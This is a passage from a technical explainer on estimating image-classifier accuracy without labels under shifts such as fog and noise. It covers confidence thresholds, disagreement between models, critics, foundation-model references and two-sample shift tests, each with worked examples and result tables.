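2. Find the cut-off that leaves exactly that share of the source scores below it.
3. On new images, count the share of scores above the cut-off. That share is the estimated accuracy.

Suppose the model classifies 800 of 1,000 source images correctly. ATC sets the cut-off just above the 200th-lowest score, so that 20% of the scores fall below it. In fog, 35% of the scores fall below the same cut-off, so ATC estimates 65% accuracy. If the true accuracy is 55%, the estimate is ten points too high.

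The cut-off doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Some wrong answers score above it and some right ones below, and on the source data these two groups are equal in size by construction. ATC assumes that they stay equal. One set of counts that fits the example shows how this fails:

| Per 1,000 images | Right, above | Wrong, above | Right, below | Wrong, below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source data | 730 | 70 | 70 | 130 |
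| Fog | 480 | 170 | 70 | 280 |

Errors above the confidence cut-off have risen from 70 to 170, while correct answers below it have stayed at 70. The difference of 100 images accounts for the ten-point error in ATC's accuracy estimate. Lower confidence scores in fog don't make the estimate less accurate as long as the errors also move below the cut-off.

Garg and colleagues prove that the two groups stay balanced in a toy problem where a classifier relies partly on a feature that usually, but not always, matches the class. ATC remains correct as that feature becomes less reliable, but it overestimates accuracy if the range of the truly informative feature shrinks. Fog might have a similar effect by reducing the contrast between an object and its background, but the toy problem is too simple to show whether it does.

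The experiments on real images compared two scores, the maximum confidence and the negative entropy, Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, which is higher when the probability is concentrated on one class. The table gives the average absolute error of the accuracy estimates, in percentage points, for a DenseNet classifier before and after temperature scaling. In the last column, the test images show subtypes of each class that were absent from training.

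| Estimate | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C | LIVING-17, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 16.5 → 11.9 | 24.6 → 8.5 | 35.7 → 26.1 |
| DoC | 13.9 → 11.1 | 13.6 → 7.9 | 31.7 → 25.7 |
| ATC, maximum confidence | 4.7 → 4.3 | 3.3 → 2.5 | 16.2 → 14.5 |
| ATC, negative entropy | 4.2 → 3.9 | 2.6 → 4.9 | 13.0 → 11.4 |

ATC is clearly the best of these methods on simulated corruptions, but its estimates are typically off by four points. That is large relative to a tolerance of five points, so whoever sets the alarm threshold has to allow for it. Temperature scaling usually helped, but it nearly doubled the error of the entropy version on ImageNet-C.

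### Using the whole table of predictions

Average confidence, DoC and ATC all reduce each image to one number and ignore which class the model chose. This discards useful evidence, because a failing classifier often predicts the same class repeatedly. *CAMA* (2026) reports that Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 images pushed the predictions of CLIP, a model that matches images to text, towards a single class, and that the effect grew with severity. If the source data contain ten equally common classes and half of today's predictions are "frog", something has probably gone wrong, even if every prediction is confident.

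To use this evidence, a monitor can put the softmax outputs into a table P, with one row for each of n images and one column for each of k classes. The nuclear norm is the sum of the table's singular values, which measure how much the rows extend in each independent direction. If all the rows are the same, only one singular value is above zero. Dividing by the largest possible sum puts the result on a scale up to 1:

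score = (sum of singular values of P) / √(min(n, k) × n)

Optimal transport starts with an assumed class mix, such as that of the source data. It assigns each image a class so that the totals match this mix. The penalty for each assignment is one minus the classifier's probability for that class, and the lowest possible average penalty is the estimated error rate.

Four images from the roadside camera are enough to compare the two with average confidence. The assumed mix is half buses and half vans.

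| Classifier's output | Average confidence | Nuclear norm | Transport estimate of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two buses and two vans, all with probability 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Four buses, all with probability 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 50% |
| Four even splits between bus and van | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |

If the photos show two buses and two vans, half the predictions in the second row are wrong. Average confidence does not reflect these errors, but the nuclear norm drops. The transport method estimates the accuracy correctly because it has to change two certain bus predictions to vans, and each change counts as a full error.

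MaNo also works on the whole table but doesn't measure spread. It normalises the logits so that each row adds up to one, using the ordinary exponential or, when the softmax outputs are on average close enough to an even split, 1 + z + z²/2. It then raises every entry to the fourth power, averages the results, and takes the fourth root. Large entries dominate, so the score rises with confidence. But each row contributes separately, and the score doesn't change if a confident "van" prediction is replaced with an equally confident "bus".

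Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, compared twelve such scores over the 95 corrupted versions of ImageNet. They report R², the share of the variation in accuracy that a straight line fitted to the scores explains. A score with a high R² moves with accuracy but does not necessarily equal it. The nuclear norm, for instance, gives an estimate in percentage points only after a line is fitted on labelled test sets.

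| Score | Average of five models, ImageNet-C | ConvNeXt, ImageNet-C | ConvNeXt, 3D corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.876 | 0.543 | 0.969 |
| ATC | 0.859 | 0.409 | 0.982 |
| MaNo | 0.814 | 0.391 | 0.936 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.981 | 0.967 | 0.976 |
| Optimal transport | 0.979 | 0.957 | 0.961 |

Most of the nuclear norm's advantage over ATC on ImageNet-C comes from ConvNeXt. ATC already reached 0.977 on DenseNet, the kind of network Garg and colleagues tested. ATC did slightly better than the nuclear norm on 3D Common Corruptions (last column), which includes depth-based fog and blur. Measuring spread across classes therefore helps mainly with models whose confidence stops tracking accuracy. Developers can check whether their model does this using their own corruption set.

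### When the true class mix changes

The nuclear norm and transport can be too low when the mix of classes really changes. Suppose the camera's street becomes a bus lane, and all four images in the second row of the bus-and-van table really show buses, so every prediction is right. Average confidence is correct at 1.00, but the nuclear norm is still 0.71 and transport still estimates an accuracy of 50%. The table of predictions is the same whether the classifier has collapsed onto one class or the street has filled with buses.

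To test the effect of class imbalance, Deng and colleagues removed images from some classes of ImageNet-C. The nuclear norm and optimal transport held up as long as the rarest class had at least 0.4 times as many images as the most common, and became less reliable below that. Scores that measure only spread did badly at every level of imbalance, while average confidence and DoC tracked accuracy throughout. Traffic is much more uneven than 0.4 to 1, but the relevant measure for a road camera is how far the class mix moves from the mix in the reference set. A signal based on spread could raise a false alarm every rush hour, when that mix changes.

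One remedy is to adapt the scores to a known or estimated class mix, as Deng and colleagues suggest. An operator with traffic counts could then update the assumed share of buses. But a fixed reference has an advantage if the predicted mix changes because the model is failing. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found that transport against the training mix gave steadier estimates than average confidence did as the predicted mix changed, with most errors below ten points. The study tested radar detectors rather than cameras.

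According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), research on label-free estimates has mostly relied on strong assumptions about where a change comes from, commonly covariate shift.

### Learning where the errors lie

ATC uses one cut-off for every class, although a confidence of 0.8 may be reliable for a bus but not for a van. Softmax also discards information. Logits of 5 and 3 give the same probabilities as logits of 2 and 0, because only the difference counts. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the logits directly and learns which regions of logit space contain correct predictions and which contain errors.

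ALSA places a set of reference points, or anchors, among the logits of labelled source images. Each anchor has a position a, a peak p that is positive where answers tend to be right and negative where they tend to be wrong, and a value v that controls how quickly its influence fades. The total influence on an image with logits z is

I(z) = Σ p × exp(−v² × d(z, a)²)

where the sum runs over the anchors and d is one minus the cosine of the angle between z and a. A sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−I)), turns the total into the probability that the answer is right. Suppose two anchors are near an image, both with v = 2. One has a peak of 3 at a distance of 0.5 and contributes 1.10. The other has a peak of −2 at a distance of 0.2 and contributes −1.70. The total is −0.60, so the answer has a 35% chance of being right. The average over all the images is the estimated accuracy.

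Training adjusts each anchor's position, peak and fading rate until the predicted accuracy on the source data matches the actual accuracy. If an image is too far from every anchor, ALSA sets the probability of a correct prediction to chance level, which is one divided by the number of classes.

The results, again as the average mistake in percentage points, are mixed:

| Test images | Average confidence | ATC | Optimal transport | ALSA |
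|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 6.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 9.5 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| ImageNetV2 (re-collected photographs) | 3.6 | 0.8 | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| MNIST-M (digits on photographic backgrounds) | 13.3 | 13.6 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Office-31 (objects from a different image source) | 38.7 | 41.6 | 11.4 | 7.8 |

ALSA did best where the look or source of the pictures changed, and ATC was sometimes very wrong there. On the two sets of simulated weather, noise and blur, both ATC and optimal transport did better than ALSA. Liu and colleagues note that ALSA tends to overestimate accuracy under extreme corruption, as expected of a method that learns from source images alone and assumes that logits in a given region mean the same thing in new conditions. Based on these results, the older and simpler ATC is a better choice than ALSA for monitoring fog and sensor noise, while ALSA is more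 suitable for unfamiliar visual styles.

### Precision and recall

A model can have high accuracy and still make the errors that matter most. If 5% of patients have a collapsed lung, a model that never finds one is still 95% accurate. Doctors need to know the recall, the share of sick patients that the model flags, and the precision, the share of flagged patients who are sick. *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues, 2025) extends ATC and DoC to estimate recall and precision for chest X-rays.

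This version of ATC sets two confidence cut-offs on the source data. The first is chosen so that the share of flagged images scoring above it equals the precision, and the second so that the share of unflagged images scoring above it equals the share that are truly healthy. If the model flags 200 of 1,000 new X-rays, and 70% of the flagged images and 95% of the unflagged ones score above their cut-offs, the method estimates 140 true alarms, 60 false alarms, 760 healthy patients correctly left unflagged and 40 missed patients. The estimated accuracy is therefore 90%, the precision 70%, and the recall 140/180, or 78%.

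Flühmann and colleagues trained models for three conditions on each of three X-ray collections and tested them on the other two collections. The average mistakes, in percentage points, were:

| Estimate | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 6.4 | 12.4 | 47.6 |
| ATC with one cut-off | 6.4 | 16.0 | 23.6 |
| ATC with two cut-offs | 2.8 | 10.5 | 14.8 |

The second cut-off helps on all three measures. But an error of ten points in the recall estimate is still large for a hospital, and a good estimate of accuracy evidently doesn't guarantee good estimates of other measures.

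In one controlled test, the researchers added white bars to the X-rays so that the model learned to associate them with disease, then weakened that association in the test images. All the estimates followed the decline in performance but remained too optimistic. In a second test, they varied the share of patients with fluid around the lungs from 5% to 95%, compared with 38% in the source data, and all the methods performed poorly.

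Precision depends heavily on the share of patients who are sick. Suppose a model flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. Its precision is 83% when 38% of patients are sick, but only 30% when 5% are, even though sick and healthy patients each look the same as before and receive the same range of scores. The cut-offs still reflect the old mix, in which a confident flag was usually right. Flühmann and colleagues therefore recommend running a separate check for data shifts alongside any confidence-based accuracy estimate.

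## Estimating accuracy from disagreement between predictions

A classifier's own probabilities are of little use for detecting its confident errors. A second classifier may give a different answer for the same photograph, in which case at least one of the two is wrong. A monitor can count these disagreements without labels.

Two networks can agree on nearly every clear image and still disagree in fog, because training constrains their answers only on images like the source data. One network may recognise a bus mainly by its row of windows and another mainly by its outline, so both label a clear photograph "bus". Fog may hide the windows and leave the outline visible, changing only the first network's answer. But if both networks rely on the windows, both can make the same mistake. This is a particular risk when they were trained on the same images or started from the same pretrained network.

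Suppose classifiers A, B and C all label ten clear photographs correctly, and then fog arrives.

| Photo | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | bus | bus | bus | bus | bus | van | van | van | van | van |
| A | van | van | van | van | bus | van | van | van | van | van |
| B | bus | bus | van | van | bus | bus | bus | van | van | van |
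| C | van | van | van | van | bus | van | van | van | van | van |

Each classifier makes four mistakes. A and B disagree on photos 1, 2, 6 and 7, so a monitor that treats disagreement as error correctly estimates an error rate of 40%. A and C never disagree, so the same monitor estimates an error rate of zero. In general, two models with the same error rate e can disagree on any fraction of the images from 0 to 2e.

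### When disagreement equals error

In practice the disagreement rate is often close to e itself. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained the same network repeatedly on the same images, changing only the starting weights or the order of the images. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, networks with different starting weights had an average error rate of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of the test images. The generalisation disagreement equality is the exact version of this pattern:

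E[P(f(X) ≠ g(X))] = E[P(f(X) ≠ Y)]

Here f and g come from two separate training runs, and E averages over possible runs.

The equality holds if the collection of such networks is calibrated, with the share of networks that choose a class serving as its probability. Suppose that for each image in a group, 80% of the networks choose "bus" and 20% choose "van". Two randomly chosen networks disagree with a probability of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If the collection is calibrated, 80% of the images show buses and 20% show vans. A random network is wrong on a bus 20% of the time and on a van 80% of the time, so its error rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, also 0.32. Now suppose that in fog the networks still split 80 to 20, but half the images show buses and half show vans. The disagreement rate stays at 0.32, while the error rate rises to 0.50.

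Kirsch and Gal (2022) point out in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that the method is circular, because checking this calibration condition on new images requires labels. They also found that calibration gets worse as the networks disagree more, so the estimate becomes less reliable just when it is needed.

Jiang and colleagues tested style changes using photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. With pretrained networks, the equality held approximately for most pairs of training and test styles. Two of the three exceptions were networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches. These exceptions matter because most deployed models learn from photographs.

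### Agreement-on-the-line

With a larger collection of models, a monitor can estimate how disagreement relates to error instead of assuming that the two are equal. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) examined hundreds of networks on more than 20 test sets. They plotted each network's accuracy on new images against its accuracy on source images, and did the same for the agreement rate of each pair of networks. The agreement rates lay close to a straight line when the accuracies did, with nearly the same slope and intercept, and were scattered when the accuracies were.

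The lines are straight only after a transformation, Φ⁻¹, that converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. It turns 50% into 0 and 84% into about 1. The relation for accuracy A is

Φ⁻¹(A(new)) = a × Φ⁻¹(A(source)) + b

Agreement rates can be computed without labels, so the monitor fits a and b to them and then applies the formula to accuracy. For fog in CIFAR-10-C, a was 0.870 and b was −0.239. A network with 95% accuracy on clean images has a transformed value of 1.645. The formula changes this to 1.19, which corresponds to an estimated accuracy of 88.3%. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.4%.

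A refined method, ALine-D, also uses the monitored network's agreement with each of the others. Each pair of networks gives an equation with two unknown accuracies, so the method needs at least three networks. The table shows average errors in percentage points. "Plain disagreement" treats the disagreement rate as the error rate.

| Test images | ALine-D | ATC | Average confidence | Plain disagreement |
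|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 1.45 | 1.78 | 4.47 | 3.47 |
| CIFAR-10-C, snow | 1.32 | 1.31 | 5.94 | 2.57 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (re-collected photographs) | 3.93 | 4.35 | 8.23 | 5.42 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides from another hospital) | 5.47 | 11.93 | 13.30 | 6.79 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 4.95 | 12.12 | 4.46 | 7.35 |

An operator can check without labels whether the agreement rates lie on a line. On Camelyon17 the R² of the line was only 0.23, which is a clear warning. But a good fit doesn't establish that the accuracy line has the same slope. On CIFAR-10.2 the agreement rates fitted a line with an R² of 0.996, yet this line was significantly steeper than the one for accuracy. If every network in the collection makes similar mistakes in fog, the agreement rates could fit a line just as closely but lie well above the true accuracies.

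Most of these tests used at least 150 networks. An operator with only one network can instead use copies saved at different points in its training. Baek and colleagues found that this gave accuracy estimates with average errors of 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNetV2. The matching slopes appeared only for neural networks, not for random forests or other older classifiers.

### Altered copies of one image

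Neighbourhood invariance, which Ng and colleagues proposed in 2022, needs only one model. The monitor makes several altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it or shifting its colours slightly, and classifies them all. The image's score is the share of copies that receive the most common answer:

score = maxₖ (number of copies classified as k) / (number of copies)

If the model labels seven of ten copies of a foggy bus photo "van" and three "bus", the score is 0.7. A low average over many images suggests that small, irrelevant changes can alter the model's predictions. Like the nuclear norm, this average can be used to estimate accuracy only after developers fit a line relating it to accuracy on labelled test sets.

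The alterations must leave the correct label unchanged but affect the cues that the model uses. If the model labels every grey image "van", all ten copies will probably get the same wrong answer, giving a score of 1. This agreement hides the failure, as it does when two models make the same errors.

### Training a critic to disagree

A monitor can train a second model, called a critic, to contradict the deployed one, instead of relying on two models to make different mistakes. The critic must agree with the deployed model on source images but disagree with it on the new ones, which is difficult if the new images resemble the source data. If the critic succeeds, the source data do not determine the right answers for the new images.

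Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan turned this idea into an alarm called Detectron in 2023. For each batch of new images, Detectron fine-tunes copies of the model to disagree with the original on the batch and agree with it on the training data. It does the same with batches of held-out source images, and raises an alarm if disagreement on the new batch is unusually high compared with disagreement on the source batches.

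Rosenfeld and Garg used critics to put a limit on the error rate instead. Their disagreement discrepancy, also from 2023, is the disagreement between the deployed model f and another model g on new images, minus their disagreement on source images:

Δ(f, g) = P(f(X) ≠ g(X) on new images) − P(f(X) ≠ g(X) on source images)

If g always gave the correct label, Δ would be exactly the rise in f's error rate. Nobody has such a model, so the method trains a critic to make Δ as large as possible and assumes that the correct labels would not make it any larger. Suppose f has a source error rate of 5%, and the critic disagrees with f on 3% of source images and 18% of new ones. Then Δ is 15 points, and the limit on the new error rate is 20% plus an allowance for sampling error:

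√[(n + 4m) log(1/δ) / (2nm)]

n is the number of source images, m is the number of new images, and δ is the accepted chance that sampling error makes the limit fail. With 2,000 source images and δ = 0.01, the allowance alone is 22.5 points for 50 new images, so the guarantee is of little use for small batches. The allowance is still 7.6 points for 2,000 new images.

The method trains the critic with the ordinary classification loss on source images, using f's predictions as the labels. On new images, it uses a loss that falls as the critic's logit for f's predicted class drops below the average of its other logits. The two losses conflict when some new images look like source images, as some frames from a partly foggy day would. The critic then disagrees with f more than it should, which makes the limit too pessimistic.

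Mishra and Liu (2025) reduce this conflict in *ODD* by training another classifier to distinguish new images from source images. They multiply each new image's disagreement loss by the probability that it is new. A clear frame with a probability of 0.1 therefore has little influence on the critic, while a foggy one with 0.95 keeps nearly all of its weight. They tested the method on changes in image source, object subtype and visual style. The table gives results for critics that used the deployed model's logits.

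| Method | Average error (points) | Cases where it did not overestimate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ATC | 6.6 | 29% |
| Optimal transport | 7.0 | 25% |
| Disagreement discrepancy | 15.3 | 99% |
| ODD | 11.9 | 93% |

ODD is closer to the true accuracy than the original limit, but it overestimated accuracy in 7% of cases, although the target was at most 1%. Neither limit can serve directly as an alarm with a tolerance of five points, because an estimate that is typically 12 points too low would set it off even when accuracy had not changed.

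Critics are trained to disagree with the deployed model, so they can expose errors that ordinary models share. But these critics see only the deployed network's features or logits. If fog gives a bus the same features as a van on a clear day, any critic has to call both "van". Mishra and Liu found a related weakness in networks trained to produce similar features for source and new images. For these networks, both methods overestimated accuracy in about a quarter of cases.

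### D3M and its detection rates

D3M, the batch monitor that Nguyen and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, replaces the critic with random sampling. It works as follows:

1. Train the classifier with a Bayesian last layer. An ordinary last layer produces one logit per class, while this one produces a normal distribution for each logit. The deployed answer is the class with the highest average probability over draws from these distributions.
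2. Draw a batch of m held-out source images, with replacement.
3. For each image, draw 5,000 sets of logits. Divide them by a temperature, apply the softmax, and pick a class at random according to the resulting probabilities. This produces 5,000 alternative sets of answers for the batch.
4. Find the share of images on which each alternative set differs from the deployed answers, and keep the largest share.
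5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 1,000 of these maximum disagreement rates. The alarm threshold is their 1 − α quantile, where α is the intended false alarm rate.
6. After deployment, apply steps 3 and 4 to each batch of m new images, and raise an alarm if the maximum reaches the threshold.

Suppose batches contain 50 images, α is 0.10, and the threshold is 0.24. If one of the 5,000 alternative sets differs from the deployed answers on 15 of the 50 new images, the maximum is at least 0.30 and the monitor raises an alarm.

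Nguyen and colleagues pick classes at random because sampling only the last layer produced too little variety. D3M therefore still depends on confidence. If step 3's softmax gives the deployed answer a probability of 0.93, the sampled answer differs 7% of the time, whether or not the deployed answer is right. The Bayesian layer may reduce confidence on unfamiliar images, but if it doesn't, D3M can miss the same confident errors as the signals in the previous section.

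The table compares detection rates at α = 0.10. The deep ensemble is a set of separately trained networks, and its alarm depends on a change in the entropy of their predictions.

| Test and batch size | D3M | Detectron | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, 10 images | .40 ± .10 | .37 ± .05 | .33 ± .05 |
| CIFAR-10.1, 20 images | .45 ± .10 | .54 ± .05 | .52 ± .05 |
| CIFAR-10.1, 50 images | .74 ± .12 | .83 ± .04 | .68 ± .05 |
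| Camelyon17, 10 images | .89 ± .20 | .97 ± .02 | .14 ± .03 |
| Camelyon17, 20 images | .93 ± .05 | 1.00 ± .00 | .26 ± .04 |
| Camelyon17, 50 images | .99 ± .02 | .96 ± .02 | .82 ± .04 |

Detectron did better in four of the six rows. D3M's results varied more, with a standard deviation of 20 points across ten training runs on Camelyon17 at 10 images per batch. Detectron's spreads are about what chance alone would produce in 100 yes-or-no tests, so they may not fully reflect variation between training runs. With 200 images per batch, D3M detected 99% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches and all of the Camelyon17 batches.

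D3M's figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Nguyen and colleagues chose its settings partly for a high detection rate on each task, and counted only runs whose false alarm rate on source images was below 0.10. An operator can apply the same false alarm check, but can't tune the monitor on a failure that hasn't happened yet. The operator could tune it on simulated corruptions instead, but the image tests used only natural changes, so they don't establish how well D3M detects fog, noise or blur. Nguyen and colleagues tested for false alarms under harmless changes using hospital records, not images.

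Larger batches do not always help. Nguyen and colleagues analyse an idealised version of the method with two classes, considering all the alternative models that fit the source data acceptably. If the maximum disagreement between any of these models and the deployed model is no greater on new images than on source images, the detection rate stays around the false alarm rate, whatever the batch size. A more accurate deployed model makes this less likely, because it leaves less room for disagreement on source images.

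### A foundation model as the second opinion

Foundation models learn from very large and varied datasets, so they may remain accurate under changes that cause a specialised classifier to fail. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a foundation model to provide a second set of predictions in a method called FRAP. They tested CLIP and SigLIP, which classify an image by comparing it with the names of the classes.

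The raw scores of these foundation models give nearly equal probabilities to every class. FRAP therefore uses the unlabelled new images to choose a temperature that makes the foundation model's probabilities as similar as possible to the deployed model's. It then averages the two sets of probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model. To score an image, FRAP multiplies the deployed model's probability for each class by the averaged probability and adds up the results. As in ATC, a cut-off from the source data determines which scores count as errors.

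Suppose the deployed model classifies an image of a bus in fog as "van" with probability 0.93 and "bus" with 0.07, while CLIP gives 0.30 and 0.70. The weights are 0.57 for the deployed model and 0.43 for CLIP, so the averaged probabilities are 0.66 for "van" and 0.34 for "bus", and the score is 0.64. If CLIP had instead given "van" 0.70 and "bus" 0.30, the score would have been 0.78. With a cut-off of 0.70, FRAP counts the deployed model's answer as wrong in the first case and right in the second.

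The benefit varied greatly between corruption sets. This table shows average errors in percentage points. The random reference uses random probabilities in place of the foundation model's output.

| Test images | FRAP with CLIP | FRAP with SigLIP | FRAP with random reference | ATC, maximum confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 3.24 | 7.68 | 12.61 | 14.11 |
| ImageNet-C | 4.76 | 3.74 | 2.99 | 2.57 |
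| Average of 18 test groups | 6.53 | 7.32 | 8.10 | 8.45 |

CLIP helped greatly on CIFAR-10-C, but random numbers worked better than CLIP on ImageNet-C. ATC's error on CIFAR-10-C was much larger in the FRAP tests than in those by Garg and colleagues, perhaps because the FRAP tests included networks saved partway through training. Part of CLIP's advantage on CIFAR-10-C may therefore come from ATC's poor performance in these tests.

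A foundation model's predictions can also be unreliable on a specialised task. On satellite photographs, treating CLIP's predictions as the correct labels gave an average error of 40.86 points. FRAP reduced this to 3.42 by combining CLIP's predictions with the deployed model's and setting a cut-off on source data.

These results average over many corruptions, so they don't show what happens when both models fail in the same fog. InternVL3.5-2B's accuracy, for example, fell to 24% in the thickest fog. If a second model guessed evenly and independently among the four options, the two would agree on 25% of the questions, which is close to the true accuracy. If both models chose "van" for every grey image, they would agree on all of them and the failure would go undetected. A second model can therefore expose the failure even if it is no more accurate in fog, as long as it makes different errors.

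A foundation model trained on large and varied data can still make the same errors as the deployed model. In the *CAMA* experiments, Gaussian noise pushed CLIP's predictions towards a single class, and a deployed model that collapsed onto the same class would agree with CLIP. If the foundation model fails in milder fog than the deployed model does, its errors cause false alarms.

Developers can use their own corruption set to measure how often the deployed model and the foundation model give the same wrong answer. If the deployed model misclassifies 400 of 1,000 foggy images and the foundation model gives the same wrong answer on 300 of those 400, disagreement can reveal at most 100 of the errors. This overlap may change with the severity of the corruption, so developers need to repeat the count at each level.

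### Computation and stored data

| Method | Work for new images | What the monitor keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain disagreement | One pass through each of two networks | A second network |
| ALine-D | One pass through every network in the collection | The networks, their source accuracies and agreement rates |
| Neighbourhood invariance | One pass for every altered copy | A way to convert scores into accuracy |
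| Detectron | Fine-tuning for each batch | The training data |
| Disagreement discrepancy | Training critics for each new dataset | Source features or logits |
| ODD | Training critics and a classifier that separates new from source images | Source features or logits |
| D3M | One pass, then sampling from the last layer | 1,000 maximum disagreement rates, or just the threshold |
| FRAP | One pass through each of two models, then fitting a temperature | The foundation model and a cut-off |

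Detectron is hard to run on a roadside camera with little memory, and a hospital may not be allowed to keep the patient images Detectron needs. D3M does most of its work before deployment. Training and calibration took less than 10 minutes for CIFAR-10 and less than an hour for Camelyon17, although searching for good settings takes additional time. D3M also requires a model with a Bayesian last layer, so an operator can't simply add it to a supplier's finished product. Plain disagreement needs only the two models' predicted classes, and FRAP needs only their class scores.

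## Testing whether the images have changed

A monitor can also use a two-sample test to compare the new images with the source images, and raise an alarm if the two sets seem to come from different distributions. The test returns a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the distribution has not changed. If the monitor raises an alarm when the p-value is below 0.05, a single test on unchanged images has about a 5% chance of a false alarm. Repeated tests need a correction, which a later section covers.

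A 224-by-224-pixel photograph contains about 150,000 colour values, and a few hundred photographs are too few to compare distributions with that many dimensions. So the monitor usually first reduces each image to a shorter list of numbers, such as the classifier's probabilities or features from one of its inner layers.

### Three ways to compare two sets

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, or KS test, compares one number at a time. For every value z, it finds the share of source images at or below z and the share of new images at or below z, and keeps the largest gap:

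D = max over z of |F(source, z) − F(new, z)|

Suppose the number is the probability of "bus", and there are 100 images in each set. At z = 0.6 the shares are 20% and 45%, and no other value gives a larger gap, so D is 0.25. The p-value is about 0.004.

The monitor runs one such test per class, and each test is another chance of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. The "bus" result triggers an alarm with ten classes, where the p-value has to fall below 0.005, but not with 1,000 classes, where it has to fall below 0.00005.

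Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares all the features at once. It measures the similarity of two images with features x and y as k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical features and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant σ sets how quickly the similarity fades. Then

MMD² = average k within source + average k within new − 2 × average k between the sets

If these averages are 0.60, 0.58 and 0.57, MMD² is 0.04. To get a p-value, the monitor repeatedly shuffles all the images into two random groups and recalculates MMD². If 10 of 1,000 shuffles give 0.04 or more, the p-value is about 0.01.

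A monitor can also train a classifier to distinguish old images from new ones, using half the images for training and the other half for testing. If the old and new images match, its accuracy on the test half should be about 50%. Guessing would get at least 120 of 200 test images (60%) right only 0.3% of the time. With 20 test images, 60% accuracy is weak evidence of a change, because guessing does at least that well 25% of the time.

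### The comparison in Failing Loudly

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these tests in *Failing Loudly*, using handwritten digits from MNIST and photographs from CIFAR-10. They added Gaussian noise to the images, rotated, moved and zoomed them, made tiny adversarial changes that mislead the classifier, removed images of one class, and combined some of these shifts. They varied the strength of the shifts, the share of images affected (10%, 50% or 100%) and the number of new images. The table shows average detection rates at a significance level of 0.05.

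| Test | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS on softmax outputs | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on autoencoder features | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Old-versus-new classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The autoencoder is a network that compresses images, and the version in the table had random, untrained weights. The KS test on softmax outputs did best overall. It is also convenient to run, because the deployed classifier already produces those outputs.

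Detection rates varied widely around the averages, depending on the strength of the shift and the share of images affected. With 100 images, KS on softmax outputs detected the strongest noise 63% of the time and the weakest 3%. The weakest noise had one-hundredth the standard deviation of the strongest, so missing it is not necessarily a flaw in the test. Across all shifts, the detection rate with 100 images was 64% when every image had changed but only 25% when a tenth had. An operator who pools images from ten cameras could easily miss a fault in one of them.

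### What later work has changed

In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) repeated three of these tests and got detection rates that differed from the originals by three to five points on average. For Gaussian noise, KS on raw pixels took 50 images to reach a median p-value below 0.05 when all were noisy, 200 when half were, and 10,000 when a tenth were. On CIFAR-10, the same test never detected the adversarial changes with 1,000 images. In the original experiments, KS on softmax outputs detected such changes 83% of the time, averaged over both datasets. Tests on pixels can therefore miss small changes that greatly affect the classifier.

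Computation time becomes a problem with large source datasets. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, found that KS on softmax outputs took 95 seconds per batch with a million source images. Their method took less than a millisecond and was also more sensitive on batches of 50 ImageNet images. It stores ten confidence cut-offs and a lower limit on the share of source images above each one, then tests whether the shares in a new batch fall below these limits. Because it responds only to falling confidence, it can miss confident errors.

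The test based on an old-versus-new classifier has also improved. Suppose the classifier gives source images a score of about 0.2 for being new and foggy images a score of about 0.4. With a cut-off of 0.5, it labels every image old, so its accuracy is 50% and the ordinary test finds no change. *Conformal C2ST* (Bansal, Chen and Scott, 2025) instead ranks each new image's score among the scores of held-out source images. If nothing has changed, all ranks are equally likely, but in this example nearly all the foggy images would rank near the top. This version detected blur, noise and swirling distortions on CIFAR-10 more often than the ordinary test, even with a poor classifier. On small galaxy images, with a deliberately weakened classifier, ranking raised the detection rate from 40% to 74% with the same number of images.

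Some tests work on very small batches. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained a classifier on one collection of aerial photographs and applied it to another, where its accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. The Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps between the two distributions instead of taking only the largest, detected this shift consistently with just 16 images. But the best test varied with the model and the new collection.

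### Brightness, contrast and sharpness

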